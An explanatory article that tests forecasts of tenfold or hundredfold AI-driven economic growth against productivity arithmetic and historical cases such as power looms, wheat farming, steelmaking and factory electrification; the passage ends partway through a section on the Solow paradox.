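# How far AI and robots could raise labour productivity, and how past forecasts of productivity jumps have fared

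## The claim of a tenfold or hundredfold gain, and what it would require

Labour productivity is an economy's inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Over the long run, it determines how fast material living standards can rise. In rich countries it has lately grown by between half a percent and a little over 2 percent a year. Several leaders of technology companies expect AI and robots to speed up this growth so much that output would become ten or a hundred times larger.

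Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, made the best-known version of this claim on 6 November 2025, when he told Tesla's shareholders that AI and robotics could "increase the global economy by a factor of 10 or maybe 100". Molla included the line in *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla’s shareholder meeting*. In the recording of Tesla's *2025 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2025), Musk gave no date beyond "at a certain point", said he saw no obvious limit, and compared Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to an infinite money glitch. He then advised the audience to hang on to their Tesla stock. He was not a disinterested forecaster, since the shareholders had just approved a pay award for him worth up to a trillion dollars.

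Musk has given other figures for the same idea, and they are hard to reconcile. In December 2025 he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth in about five years (Benzinga, 2025). In September 2026 he guessed that US growth would be about 4 percent in 2027, up from about 2, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). That would be unusually strong growth, but far below double digits. At a G20 session that same month he said AI could add 20 to 30 percent to the world economy, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year (IANS, *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch*, 2026). The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US$30 trillion to global economy* reports him saying that humanoid robots could make the gain ten times bigger. Taken literally, that would make the economy three or four times its present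 size, not ten times.

Other forecasters give growth rates. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of whole economies doubling in the 2030s. The essay it summarises calls even double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) notes that the investment firm ARK Invest expects 7 percent growth and the research group Epoch AI sees over 20 percent as possible.

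Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he said AI would have ten times the impact at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century, and multiplied the two to get a hundred. That figure describes the pace of change, not a hundredfold rise in output, and Hassabis didn't say how much output would rise.

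### Output per hour, output per head and TFP

Musk's claim is about the size of the whole economy, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in a year. GDP can grow without anyone being better off. As the grant-maker Coefficient Giving explains, world GDP equals the number of people times their average income, so it doubles if the population doubles and average income stays the same. In the 20th century, world GDP grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year, according to the article *Eureka all day long*. At that rate it doubles every 25 years and grows roughly sixteenfold in a century. But the population roughly quadrupled over the same period, so GDP per person rose only about fourfold.

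GDP per head in turn depends on two things: how much people produce in an hour and how many hours they work. In symbols,

GDP per head = (output ÷ hours) × (hours ÷ population)

and the first bracket is labour productivity. If hours per person stay put, a tenfold rise in output per hour makes people ten times richer on average. If hours fall, the link breaks. Picture an economy that makes 1,000 loaves with 1,000 hours of work. Bring in robots, keep making 1,000 loaves, and let people work 10 hours in total. Output per human hour has gone up a hundredfold and there is not one extra loaf.

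This matters because falling hours are part of the vision. Musk told an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, according to Fortune. As human hours approach zero, output per human hour approaches infinity even if output stays flat, so the ratio no longer shows how much more is being produced. The table gives a few ways of reaching a tenfold gain, plus one case in which hours fall close to zero and output also rises sharply.

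| Output | Human hours | Output per hour | GDP per head (same population) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | unchanged | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 times | one fifth | 10 times | 2 times |
| unchanged | one tenth | 10 times | unchanged |
| 10 times | one tenth | 100 times | 10 times |

Musk was speaking of output, so his statement belongs in the first or last row and is a stronger claim than a tenfold rise in the ratio alone. Neither figure indicates who would get the goods. When Musk said in July 2026 that money would not matter by 2036, the investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would hold only if politics permitted the abundance. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the exchange in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* and notes that both men have large financial stakes in AI.

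Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment. A farm that buys a second tractor harvests more per hour without any new invention. Economists therefore also use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software and the like). TFP growth is the part of output growth not explained by more hours or more capital. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls TFP the more direct measure of what an economy can produce in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. He still works mostly with labour productivity because it is simple and familiar.

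A gain in TFP leads to a larger gain in labour productivity once firms have had time to invest. Suppose a better recipe lets a bakery make 10 percent more bread with the same ovens and staff. Each oven now earns more, so it becomes worthwhile to buy another. The bakery keeps adding ovens, raising output per baker further, until the return on one more falls back to normal.

The usual formula for output makes this exact. Write output as Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where A is TFP, K is capital, L is hours worked and a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Rearranging gives

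Y/L = A^(1/(1−a)) × (K/Y)^(a/(1−a))

If firms invest until the ratio of capital to output, K/Y, returns to its original level, output per hour is multiplied by the TFP growth factor raised to the power 1/(1−a). When a is one third, the power is 1.5, so a 10 percent gain in TFP raises output per hour by about 15 percent. A tenfold rise in output per hour then requires TFP to reach about 4.6 times its starting level, and a hundredfold rise requires about 22 times.

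If K/Y is to stay constant while output per hour rises tenfold, machines, buildings and power stations per hour worked must also rise tenfold. But a robot is capital that does the job of labour, so a world full of robots would presumably have a much higher a. At a = 0.9 the power is 10, and a TFP gain of only 26 percent would eventually be enough for a tenfold rise in output per hour. A lot of the disagreement about robots is about whether a can get close to 0.9.

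### Task, job, industry, economy

People often quote a productivity gain without saying what became more productive. The same improvement can be very large at one level and too small to notice at another.

Suppose an insurance clerk spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week drafting letters, and software makes the clerk ten times as productive at that task. The letters now take 0.8 hours, so the old week's work fits into 32.8 hours. If the clerk fills the freed time with the same mix of work, the job becomes 22 percent more productive. If clerks like this one account for 30 percent of the hours worked in insurance and nothing changes for anyone else, the industry produces about 6 percent more per hour. Syverson's rule of thumb for the effect on the whole economy is to multiply an industry's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. If insurance has 2 percent of the hours, the tenfold gain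 in drafting raises output per hour across the economy by about 0.1 percent.

Even that last number would take some luck to reach. GDP includes the insurance a company provides, and letters matter only insofar as they help to provide it. If the company just sends its customers more letters, the task and the job look more productive, but GDP barely moves. As an industry's product gets cheaper, people may also spend a smaller part of their income on it, and its later gains then add less to GDP. A measure of tasks could also miss some gains, such as those from a company redesigning its contracts so that most of the letters become unnecessary.

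So far, the solid evidence on AI is for levels below the whole economy. Syverson finds a few case studies of particular businesses convincing, but he thinks it is too early to be certain of any effect on the economy as a whole. Musk's claim is about the whole economy, where a large gain is hardest to achieve.

### How long a tenfold rise takes

At a steady annual growth rate r, a tenfold rise takes ln(10) ÷ ln(1 + r) years. A hundredfold rise takes twice as long, because it is two successive tenfold rises.

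| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | labour productivity, G7 countries, 2014–23 | 385 | 770 |
| 1.5% | US labour productivity in the 2010s | 155 | 309 |
| 2% | a round figure for good long-run growth | 116 | 233 |
| 2.2% | US labour productivity since mid-2022 | 106 | 212 |
| 3% | roughly the US boom of 1995–2004 | 78 | 156 |
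| 10% | the low end of Amodei's range | 24 | 48 |
| 30% | the threshold for "explosive" growth | 9 | 18 |
| 100% | Douglas's yearly doublings | 3 | 7 |

The G7 figure is from the OECD, as cited in the Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), and the American figures are from Syverson. "Explosive" growth usually means growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, as in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The rows for Amodei, Douglas and explosive growth refer to total output, so they describe labour productivity only if hours worked hold steady.

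A tenfold rise in labour productivity within ten years, about the horizon Musk gave for the end of money, would require growth of 26 percent a year. Over twenty years, a tenfold rise would require 12 percent a year, and a hundredfold rise would require 26 percent.

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads across most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and AI may well be another. Syverson says that general-purpose technologies have in the past added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade or two. Even 1.5 points a year for twenty years would leave output per hour only about a third higher than it would otherwise have been, far short of a tenfold gain. Syverson also says that the 5 to 10 percent yearly growth some AI boosters talk about has never occurred across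 a whole economy.

The historical record only partly supports the sceptics. *Eureka all day long* puts world growth at about 0.1 percent a year before 1700, 0.5 percent from then until 1820, and 1.9 percent by the end of the 19th century. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from the past would have called 2.8 percent absurd. But as Davidson points out, GDP per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, even as electrification and the computer arrived. Promising conditions also don't guarantee faster growth. Harford imagines an economist in the late 1960s predicting that growth was about to double, with the internet on the horizon and travel getting cheaper and faster. American growth slumped after 1970.

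### How much of the work machines would have to do

We can use growth rates to work out how long a gain would take, but not what would have to change in the work itself. A small formula is useful for that.

Take an amount of work that needs one hour. Let a share s of that hour go to activities that machines can speed up, and let them become g times faster. Those activities now take s/g of an hour. The rest still takes 1 − s. The whole job therefore takes (1 − s) + s/g of an hour, and the number of such jobs that fit into an hour is

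total gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component can speed up a program. If 20 percent of work becomes 100 times faster, the total gain is 1 / (0.8 + 0.002), or 1.25 times. If 90 percent does, the total gain is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or 9.2 times.

| Share of work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
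|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the top row, the machines' speed makes little difference to the total gain. With infinitely fast machines, the gain is 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of all work they cover, so a tenfold gain requires them to cover 90 percent and a hundredfold gain 99 percent. Machines of finite speed must cover more. If they are only ten times faster than people, they must do all the work to produce a tenfold gain.

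Musk's own estimate for AI without robots, a gain of 20 to 30 percent, matches what the formula gives when between 17 and 23 percent of the world's work becomes instantaneous. A tenfold gain would require machines to take on most of the remaining work, much of which is physical, such as building, cleaning, nursing, driving and cooking.

The formula assumes a fixed mix of activities, so every unit of output still needs as much slow work as before. After a fifth of the work has become 100 times faster, it takes up only a quarter of one percent of the working day, and speeding it up further adds almost nothing. This assumption is a weak point, because people may change what they buy and how they produce it. Suppose they shift towards the fast activities just enough to keep a fifth of their time and money there, however cheap the results become. Each further 1 percent of speed then adds a fifth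 of 1 percent to the total, however fast the work already is, and the overall gain is g^s. For a 100-fold speed-up of 20 percent of the work, this is 2.5 times instead of 1.25. For 90 percent of the work, it is 63 times instead of 9.2, and the gain would have no upper limit as machines became faster.

The argument is partly about how far cheap things can replace expensive ones, such as whether people would accept a hundred times more software in place of a nurse. Many growth economists think the slow activities are "weak links", tasks that production needs and that other tasks cannot replace. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, names this as the main reason the two camps disagree. The economist Luis Garicano, whom Harford cites, makes a similar point with the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger: the weakest component can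 decide the value of the whole. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, however, automating 30 percent of tasks may already push yearly growth above 20 percent, because the extra output pays for more computing power and more automation. The speed-up formula leaves out this loop.

The economy could also grow by adding robots as extra workers while human work stays the same. Musk told the G20 that there would be well over a billion humanoid robots in ten years, each producing five times as much as a human worker. Roughly 3.5 billion people have jobs today. A billion such robots would add the equivalent of 5 billion workers, more than all humans combined, as Musk said. That would make the world economy about 2.4 times larger, provided that the robots have the materials, energy and customers to keep them busy. On the same terms, a tenfold economy would need about 6 billion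 robots, and a hundredfold economy about 70 billion. Musk has suggested a number close to that scale, telling Tesla's shareholders that there could be tens of billions of Optimus robots, with production reaching 100 million a year and perhaps even a billion.

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, also expects full automation eventually but doubts Musk's dates. She told Fortune that AI has been getting cheaper quickly, while robots remain expensive and highly specialised. She also expects further progress in machinery to get harder, because people have been building machines on a large scale for two centuries.

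## Weaving, wheat and steel: work that did become many times more productive

Output per hour has already risen tenfold in individual kinds of work. Cotton weaving, wheat growing and steelmaking in the United States are useful cases because people recorded both the hours worked and the yards, bushels or tons produced.

| Work | Period | Gain in output per hour | Years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
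| Weaving coarse cotton cloth | 1802 to 1902 | 25 times | 100 | 3.3% |
| Growing wheat, national average | about 1800 to 1960–63 | 31 times | about 160 | 2.2% |
| Making steel | mid-1950s to 2018 | about 10 times | 63 | 3.7% |

None of these rates comes near the 26 percent a year that a tenfold gain within a decade would require. Single steps in production have sometimes gained more, such as making the stock, which is only one part of a musket. According to Atack, Margo and Rhode (2021), a worker with hand tools finished one stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers who split the job among specialised machines finished 125 to 150, or 40 to 50 times as many each.

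### Cotton weaving

A loom holds a sheet of lengthwise threads, the warp. To weave, someone raises some of them and lowers the rest, sends a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread (the weft) through the gap, and beats the new thread into place. Handloom weavers repeated these steps by hand thousands of times a day. The power looms that American mills introduced in 1814 did them automatically, and the weaver's job became dealing with stoppages caused by problems such as an empty shuttle or a broken thread.

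The economist James Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, used payroll records, loom manuals and timings of old looms that still run in museums to reconstruct what followed. Output per weaver-hour is the cloth each loom makes in an hour multiplied by the number of looms a weaver tends.

| Mills | Yards per loom-hour | Looms per weaver | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810, handloom (estimate) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
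| 1819 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1835 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 1855 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 1879, steam-powered | 4.1 | 6.0 | 25 |
| 1901 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 37 |

Mill owners automated the weaver's tasks over about eighty years. By Bessen's estimates, the first power loom raised the weaver's efficiency by 159 percent. Self-resetting temples, the clamps that keep the cloth from narrowing, added 23 percent from 1825. Belt drives made looms 55 percent faster from 1828, and a device that adjusted warp tension added 3 percent to the weaver's efficiency from 1835. The weft fork, which stopped the loom when the crosswise thread broke or ran out, spread through American mills only in the 1870s and added about 40 percent. Before that, the loom kept running without thread and the weaver had to wind it back. Steam power, better brakes and sturdier frames made looms another 37 percent faster by 1900. The Northrup loom,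 which replaced its own empty bobbins, arrived in 1895, too late to affect these figures much, and weavers of coarse cloth were still mending broken warp threads by hand.

The speed-up formula also applies within a job like weaving. Once looms wove by themselves, the number a person could mind depended on how often the looms stopped and how long each stoppage took to fix.

Together the inventions account for a gain of about 4.6 times in the weaver's efficiency, far less than 25 times. Bessen attributes much of the rest to skill. A loom that could weave four yards an hour made three if it ran 75 percent of the time, and a novice might keep it running only 20 percent. In 1842 the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts, gave its weavers three looms each instead of two. They could not keep up, so the mill slowed the looms by about 15 percent and took roughly a year and a half to return to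 the old speed. Between 1835 and 1855 output per weaver-hour in that weaving room grew by 2.9 percent a year on largely the same looms, and Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of that annual growth to new devices.

Some historians see the extra looms as exploitation, arguing that mill owners simply made weavers work harder. Bessen replies that pay per yard was highest in the first months, when extra effort would have paid best, yet output per loom was low then and recovered only later. This timing favours learning as the explanation, though Bessen grants that the weavers may have worked harder too. There is a similar dispute about the early 1900s, when mills in Japan and China ran much the same looms as British and American mills but gave each weaver far fewer of them. The economic historian Gregory Clark attributes this to how hard people worked, and Bessen to how much they had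 learned.

Cloth became much cheaper relative to wages, and factory weaving jobs multiplied. Clark attributes over half of England's economy-wide productivity gain between 1760 and 1860 to textiles. Another historian, Knick Harley, attributes 36 percent of Britain's gain between 1780 and 1860 to them.

### Wheat

The longest consistent series on wheat labour comes from *Labor Used to Produce Field Crops*, a 1964 bulletin of the US Department of Agriculture. The last column below lists the main equipment and methods that were spreading at the time.

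| Period | Hours per acre | Bushels per acre | Hours per 100 bushels | What was spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 56 | 15 | 373 | wooden plough, sickle, flail |
| About 1840 | 35 | 15 | 233 | iron and steel ploughs, first reapers and threshers |
| About 1880 | 20 | 13.2 | 152 | horse-drawn reapers, seed drills, gang ploughs |
| About 1900 | 15 | 13.9 | 108 | binders that cut and tie the grain |
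| 1935–39 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 67 | tractors, combine harvesters |
| 1950–54 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 27 | more and larger tractors and combines |
| 1960–63 | 2.9 | 25.1 | 12 | the same, with more fertiliser and better varieties |

For about 140 years wheat yields per acre did not rise, and output per hour grew only because each acre took fewer hours of work. That growth was slow, at a little over 1 percent a year through the 19th century. Then, between the late 1930s and the early 1960s, hours per acre fell by two thirds while yields nearly doubled. Output per hour rose 5.6-fold in about 25 years, or 7 percent a year.

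The machines behind that burst had existed for decades. Hiram Moore and J. Hascall invented the combine, which cuts and threshes in one pass, in 1836, and John Froelich built the first successful petrol tractor in 1892. American farms had 1,000 tractors in 1910, 246,000 in 1920 and almost 4.7 million in 1963. According to a timeline in *History of American Agriculture* (Bellis, 2023), a farmer with a tractor and a 12-foot combine needed 15 to 20 hours to produce 100 bushels of wheat in 1930. The national average was then about 70 hours, and it fell to 17 only in the late 1950s. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because the timeline assumes better yields, but the average farm seems to have been some 25 years behind a well-equipped one.

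Of these cases, wheat comes closest to a hundredfold gain. In the same timeline, producing 100 bushels took 250 to 300 hours of labour in the 1830s and three hours in 1987. That is a gain of 80 to 100 times in about 155 years, or roughly 3 percent a year.

These figures somewhat overstate how productive farming became. They leave out the hours that other people spent building tractors, making fertiliser and refining fuel, and the USDA bulletin also leaves out farmers' own time spent on repairs and paperwork. According to *Measuring Agricultural Labor Hours and the Rate of Return to Equity* (1986), the department's labour series relied mainly on standard labour requirements per acre rather than direct measurement of hours, so it assumes a level of efficiency. An alternative series showed much the same general trends.

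The price of a bushel, after inflation, fell steeply over the 20th century. Farming's share of the workforce fell even more, from 72 percent in 1820 to 38 percent in 1900 and 2.4 percent in 2000, according to Olmstead's *Agriculture*, a chapter in a collection of American historical statistics. For a long time only the share fell. The farm population rose from 22 million in 1880 to 32 million in 1910 and hardly changed until 1940, then fell to under 5 million. Farming now makes up about 1 percent of American GDP.

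### Steel

Making a ton of steel in America took nearly 15 hours of work in the 1950s and around two by 2010, according to NPR's *Productivity advances increase profits, kill jobs* (2010). *Increased Productivity is Eliminating Steel Industry Jobs, Not Imports* (2018), from the free-market think tank FEE, cites an Associated Press report that the time fell from 10.1 hours in the 1980s to 1.5 in 2018. The tenfold gain in the first table compares NPR's 1950s figure with the 2018 figure, though the two sources may not count hours in the same way. If the 10.1 hours refer to 1980, output per hour grew by about 5 percent a year from then until 2018.

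An official index suggests slower growth. FRED's *Output per Worker for Manufacturing*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics series for iron and steel mills, rose from 34 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, nearly tripling in 30 years, or 3.6 percent a year. It measures output per worker, not per hour, and does not cover the early 1980s.

Two new kinds of furnace accounted for much of the productivity gain in steelmaking. For most of the first half of the 20th century, mills refined iron into steel in open-hearth furnaces, which took many hours per batch. The basic oxygen furnace blows oxygen into molten iron to burn off the carbon, and is about 15 times as fast, according to NVCC's college textbook *Industries and Services*. This did not cut labour hours per ton fifteenfold, because a steelworks also has to smelt the ore and roll the steel.

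The electric arc furnace made it possible to skip some of that. It melts scrap, so a mill that uses one (a mini-mill) needs no ore, coking coal or blast furnace, and can start and stop quickly. Some mini-mills need only half an hour of labour per ton. Part of their advantage comes from using iron that someone else smelted years ago, so it depends on a supply of scrap.

The changeover took decades. Open hearths still made 18 percent of American steel in 1976 and were gone only by 1992, according to *Production, Energy, and Carbon Emissions*. In 1997 oxygen furnaces made 56 percent of the steel and electric arc furnaces 44 percent. Companies were also closing their older mills, which raises the industry's average productivity even if no surviving mill improves. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Productivity growth craters in iron and steel mill industry* (2016) reports that steel's TFP growth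 collapsed after 2002, although hours per ton kept falling. Much of the gain in output per hour after 2002 must therefore have come from using more equipment and bought-in materials per worker.

The steel industry employed 189,000 production workers in 2000 and made 112 million tons, according to *Economic Profile and Trends*. That is about 3.4 hours of labour per ton if each worker worked 2,000 hours a year. Steel then accounted for about 5 percent of manufacturing GDP, and so less than 1 percent of total GDP. Steel prices rose much more slowly than consumer prices between the early 1980s and 2000.

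### The Baumol effect

American output per head has grown at only about 2 percent a year, even though farming, weaving and steelmaking all became ten or more times as productive. An effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s explains much of this. His best-known example was a string quartet, which needs as many players and as many minutes to perform a piece by Beethoven as it did when Beethoven was alive.

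In a simple example, an economy has 100 hours of work and produces only cloth and haircuts. Each piece of cloth and each haircut takes an hour, and people want equal amounts, so they get 50 of each. Weaving then becomes 100 times more productive. If nobody changed jobs, there would be 5,000 pieces of cloth and still only 50 haircuts. Because people want equal amounts, weavers become barbers until about 99 hours go to haircuts and one hour to cloth. Output is then 99 of each, not quite double. A second hundredfold gain in weaving would free up most of the last weaving hour and raise output by another 1 percent.

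Spending shifts in the same way. Barbers have to earn about as much as weavers, or they would leave for the mill, so a haircut still costs an hour's wage. Cloth now costs a hundredth of that, and 99 percent of people's money goes on haircuts. Further gains in weaving therefore hardly affect the growth rate.

Slower gains have the same effect over a longer time. Suppose weaving improves by 5 percent a year and haircutting by 1 percent, starting again from equal hours. At first the economy grows by 3 percent a year. After 50 years weaving takes up an eighth of the hours and growth has fallen to 1.5 percent. After 100 years weaving takes up 2 percent of the hours and growth is 1.1 percent.

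Farming followed this path. In 1940, farmers made up 18 percent of the American labour force. If productivity in all farm work had grown as fast as it did in wheat in those years, at about 7 percent a year, it would have added some 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth in the whole economy. By 2000, only 2.4 percent of workers were left on farms, so the same growth in farm productivity would add less than 0.2 points.

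On its own, though, the effect predicts that growth should slow towards the pace of the slowest activities. Over the past 150 years it mostly hasn't, so other industries must have become the fast improvers as farming and textiles shrank, and some slow activities must have sped up too. In 1820, 72 percent of workers were on farms. By the speed-up formula, even if farm work had taken no time at all, the economy would have become only 3.6 times as productive. American output per head has since risen about twentyfold, and most of that had to come from improvements in other work and from goods that did not exist in 1820.

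### When demand keeps up

The two-good example assumes that people don't buy more cloth relative to haircuts when cloth gets cheaper. If they instead keep spending half their money on each, half the hours stay in weaving and the economy produces 5,000 pieces of cloth and 50 haircuts. By the usual measure, total output then rises tenfold. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

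If the price falls in step with the labour needed and output per hour rises by a factor A, the industry's hours change by a factor of A^(e−1), where e is the price elasticity of demand. With a 25-fold gain like the one in weaving, hours nearly double if e is 1.2 and fall to a fifth of their former level if e is 0.5.

Writing for the IMF (2015), Bessen notes that power looms eliminated 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth during the 19th century, while the number of factory weaving jobs increased. That cut is a fiftyfold gain in productivity, twice the figure in the 2008 paper. The 2008 figure excludes the work of preparing the warp, which may explain some of the difference. In *Automation and jobs* (2019), which covers two centuries of American textiles, steel and cars, Bessen finds that demand was at first so elastic that jobs grew along with productivity. Later, when people had most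 of the cloth or steel they wanted, further productivity gains reduced employment.

Demand for cloth grew partly because cloth became cheaper, but also because the American population rose from 5.3 million in 1800 to 76 million in 1900, a factor of 14. With a 25-fold gain in output per hour, each person had to buy only about 1.8 times as much cloth to keep total weaving hours the same. Some factory jobs also replaced weaving that people had done at home. The growth in jobs is therefore evidence of elastic demand, but weaker evidence than the raw numbers suggest.

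Demand for food reached its limit sooner. USDA figures in the Western Livestock Journal's *US labor productivity per hours worked has grown* (2022) show that farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2017, while output per worker rose 16 times. Hours of farm work fell by more than 80 percent. Cheaper food and a larger population, at home and abroad, did not increase demand nearly enough to make up for the labour saved.

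Even where demand kept up, it did not protect workers whose skills machines had replaced. The real wages of British handloom weavers fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Hundreds of thousands stayed at their looms anyway. Factories paid better, but there is evidence that the weavers avoided them because conditions were terrible and they would have lost control over their work.

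## Electric motors and computers: long delays, then a few strong years

Electricity and the computer are closer precedents for AI than the power loom and the combine, because they spread to nearly every industry instead of transforming one kind of work. Both took decades to raise productivity. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared the two in a 1990 paper called "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is a machine that generates electricity). He argued that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after people have rebuilt their workplaces around it, and that the rebuilding is slow.

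### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and how the whole network turned all day however few machines were in use. Just keeping the shafts moving took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

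Factories began using electric motors in about 1883, at first as replacements for steam engines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one large motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts, so nothing else about the mill had to change.

In the 1890s some firms tried "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, so managers could shut down one department while the others kept working. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 percent of the total.

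Under "unit drive", every machine got its own motor, which looked wasteful to most engineers in the 1890s. A motor serving a group of machines only has to handle their average load, because they rarely all work at full power at once, while a motor on a single machine has to handle that machine's peak load. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

The benefit came from removing the shafts. Owners could then place machines in the order in which the product needed them, so workers carried it shorter distances. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been, which mattered because lifting heavy pieces in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting them. Without slipping belts, machines ran at a steadier speed. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker collected reports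 from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers were satisfied customers, so the average gain was probably smaller, but even a fraction of the reported gain would be worth far more than the coal saved.

Attaching a motor to a machine brought few of these benefits if the machine stayed in its old place in the row. Factories had to change their layout, and often the building too. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the best arrangement was a single-storey plant with materials flowing through in a line, which was also cheaper to build because its walls and roof didn't have to support heavy shafts. Few owners wanted to scrap a multi-storey factory that still worked, so unit drive spread mainly as firms built new plants.

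Machine tools and the power supply also had to change. In 1901 machine tools still came with pulleys for belts, and makers took years to redesign them around a motor. Cheap power was scarce. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, which small firms could seldom afford to do. By 1919 they were buying power for 57 percent of it from utilities, whose prices had fallen sharply after about 1914. Even so, a General Electric engineer recommended group drive for many uses in 1926.

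The table combines Devine's figures for motors with the productivity indexes he took from the economist John Kendrick, reset so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 motors supplied more than half the power in American factories, yet output per hour had grown by only 1.2 percent a year over the previous two decades. In the next ten years it grew by 5.6 percent a year. Output per unit of capital had been falling, partly because firms often added motors to their existing equipment instead of replacing it, but it rose by half in the 1920s.

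### How much of the 1920s was electricity?

Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing rose by 76 percent between 1919 and 1929, according to the Kendrick estimates that David and Wright use. It had grown by less than 1 percent a year over the previous three decades. Starting from 1919, an unusual year just after a war, might explain the jump, so David and Wright also fitted trend lines to output per hour. Growth still rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in 1919–29.

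They also found that TFP growth was faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause rather than a few star industries. Capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most. According to an unsigned online summary of David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, he estimated that differences in how many motors industries installed on their machines account for about half of the roughly 5-percentage-point rise in manufacturing TFP growth.

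David later came to think that the technology alone could not explain the surge. For the other half, he and Wright point to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged over a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the war, and Congress then sharply restricted it with laws in 1921 and 1924. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. They had a strong reason to save labour just as electricity gave them a way to do it.

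British factories electrified quickly between the wars and by the late 1930s had roughly caught up with American ones. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, and capital productivity rose in every branch. Electrification seems to have helped both countries in broadly the same way, but Britain gained much less. David and Wright think that American workers' schooling and American firms' experience with high wages account for part of the gap. Britain was also losing export markets and struggling with an overvalued pound, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

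The electric motor's contribution also depends on what counts as electrification. Ford's assembly line and machines for moving materials around a plant spread in the same years, and some of those machines didn't need electric power. David and Wright treat both as contributing to electrification, but counting them separately would give the motor less credit.

Factories were only one part of the economy. In the 1920s, TFP rose by 22 percent, or 2 percent a year, in the whole private economy and by 14 percent on farms.

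### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the productivity paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives the official figures as they stood in the late 1990s. Output per hour had grown by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, by 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988 and by 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996. Later revisions raised growth in the 1980s and early 1990s to about 1.5 percent a year, which was still only about half the 1950–1972 rate, even though businesses were buying computers in large numbers.

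Some economists blamed the statistics for the slowdown. To measure real output, statisticians divide what people spend by a price index, so if the index overstates inflation, they understate growth. A government commission led by Michael Boskin concluded in the 1990s that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. But this error could explain a slowdown only if it had become larger over time.

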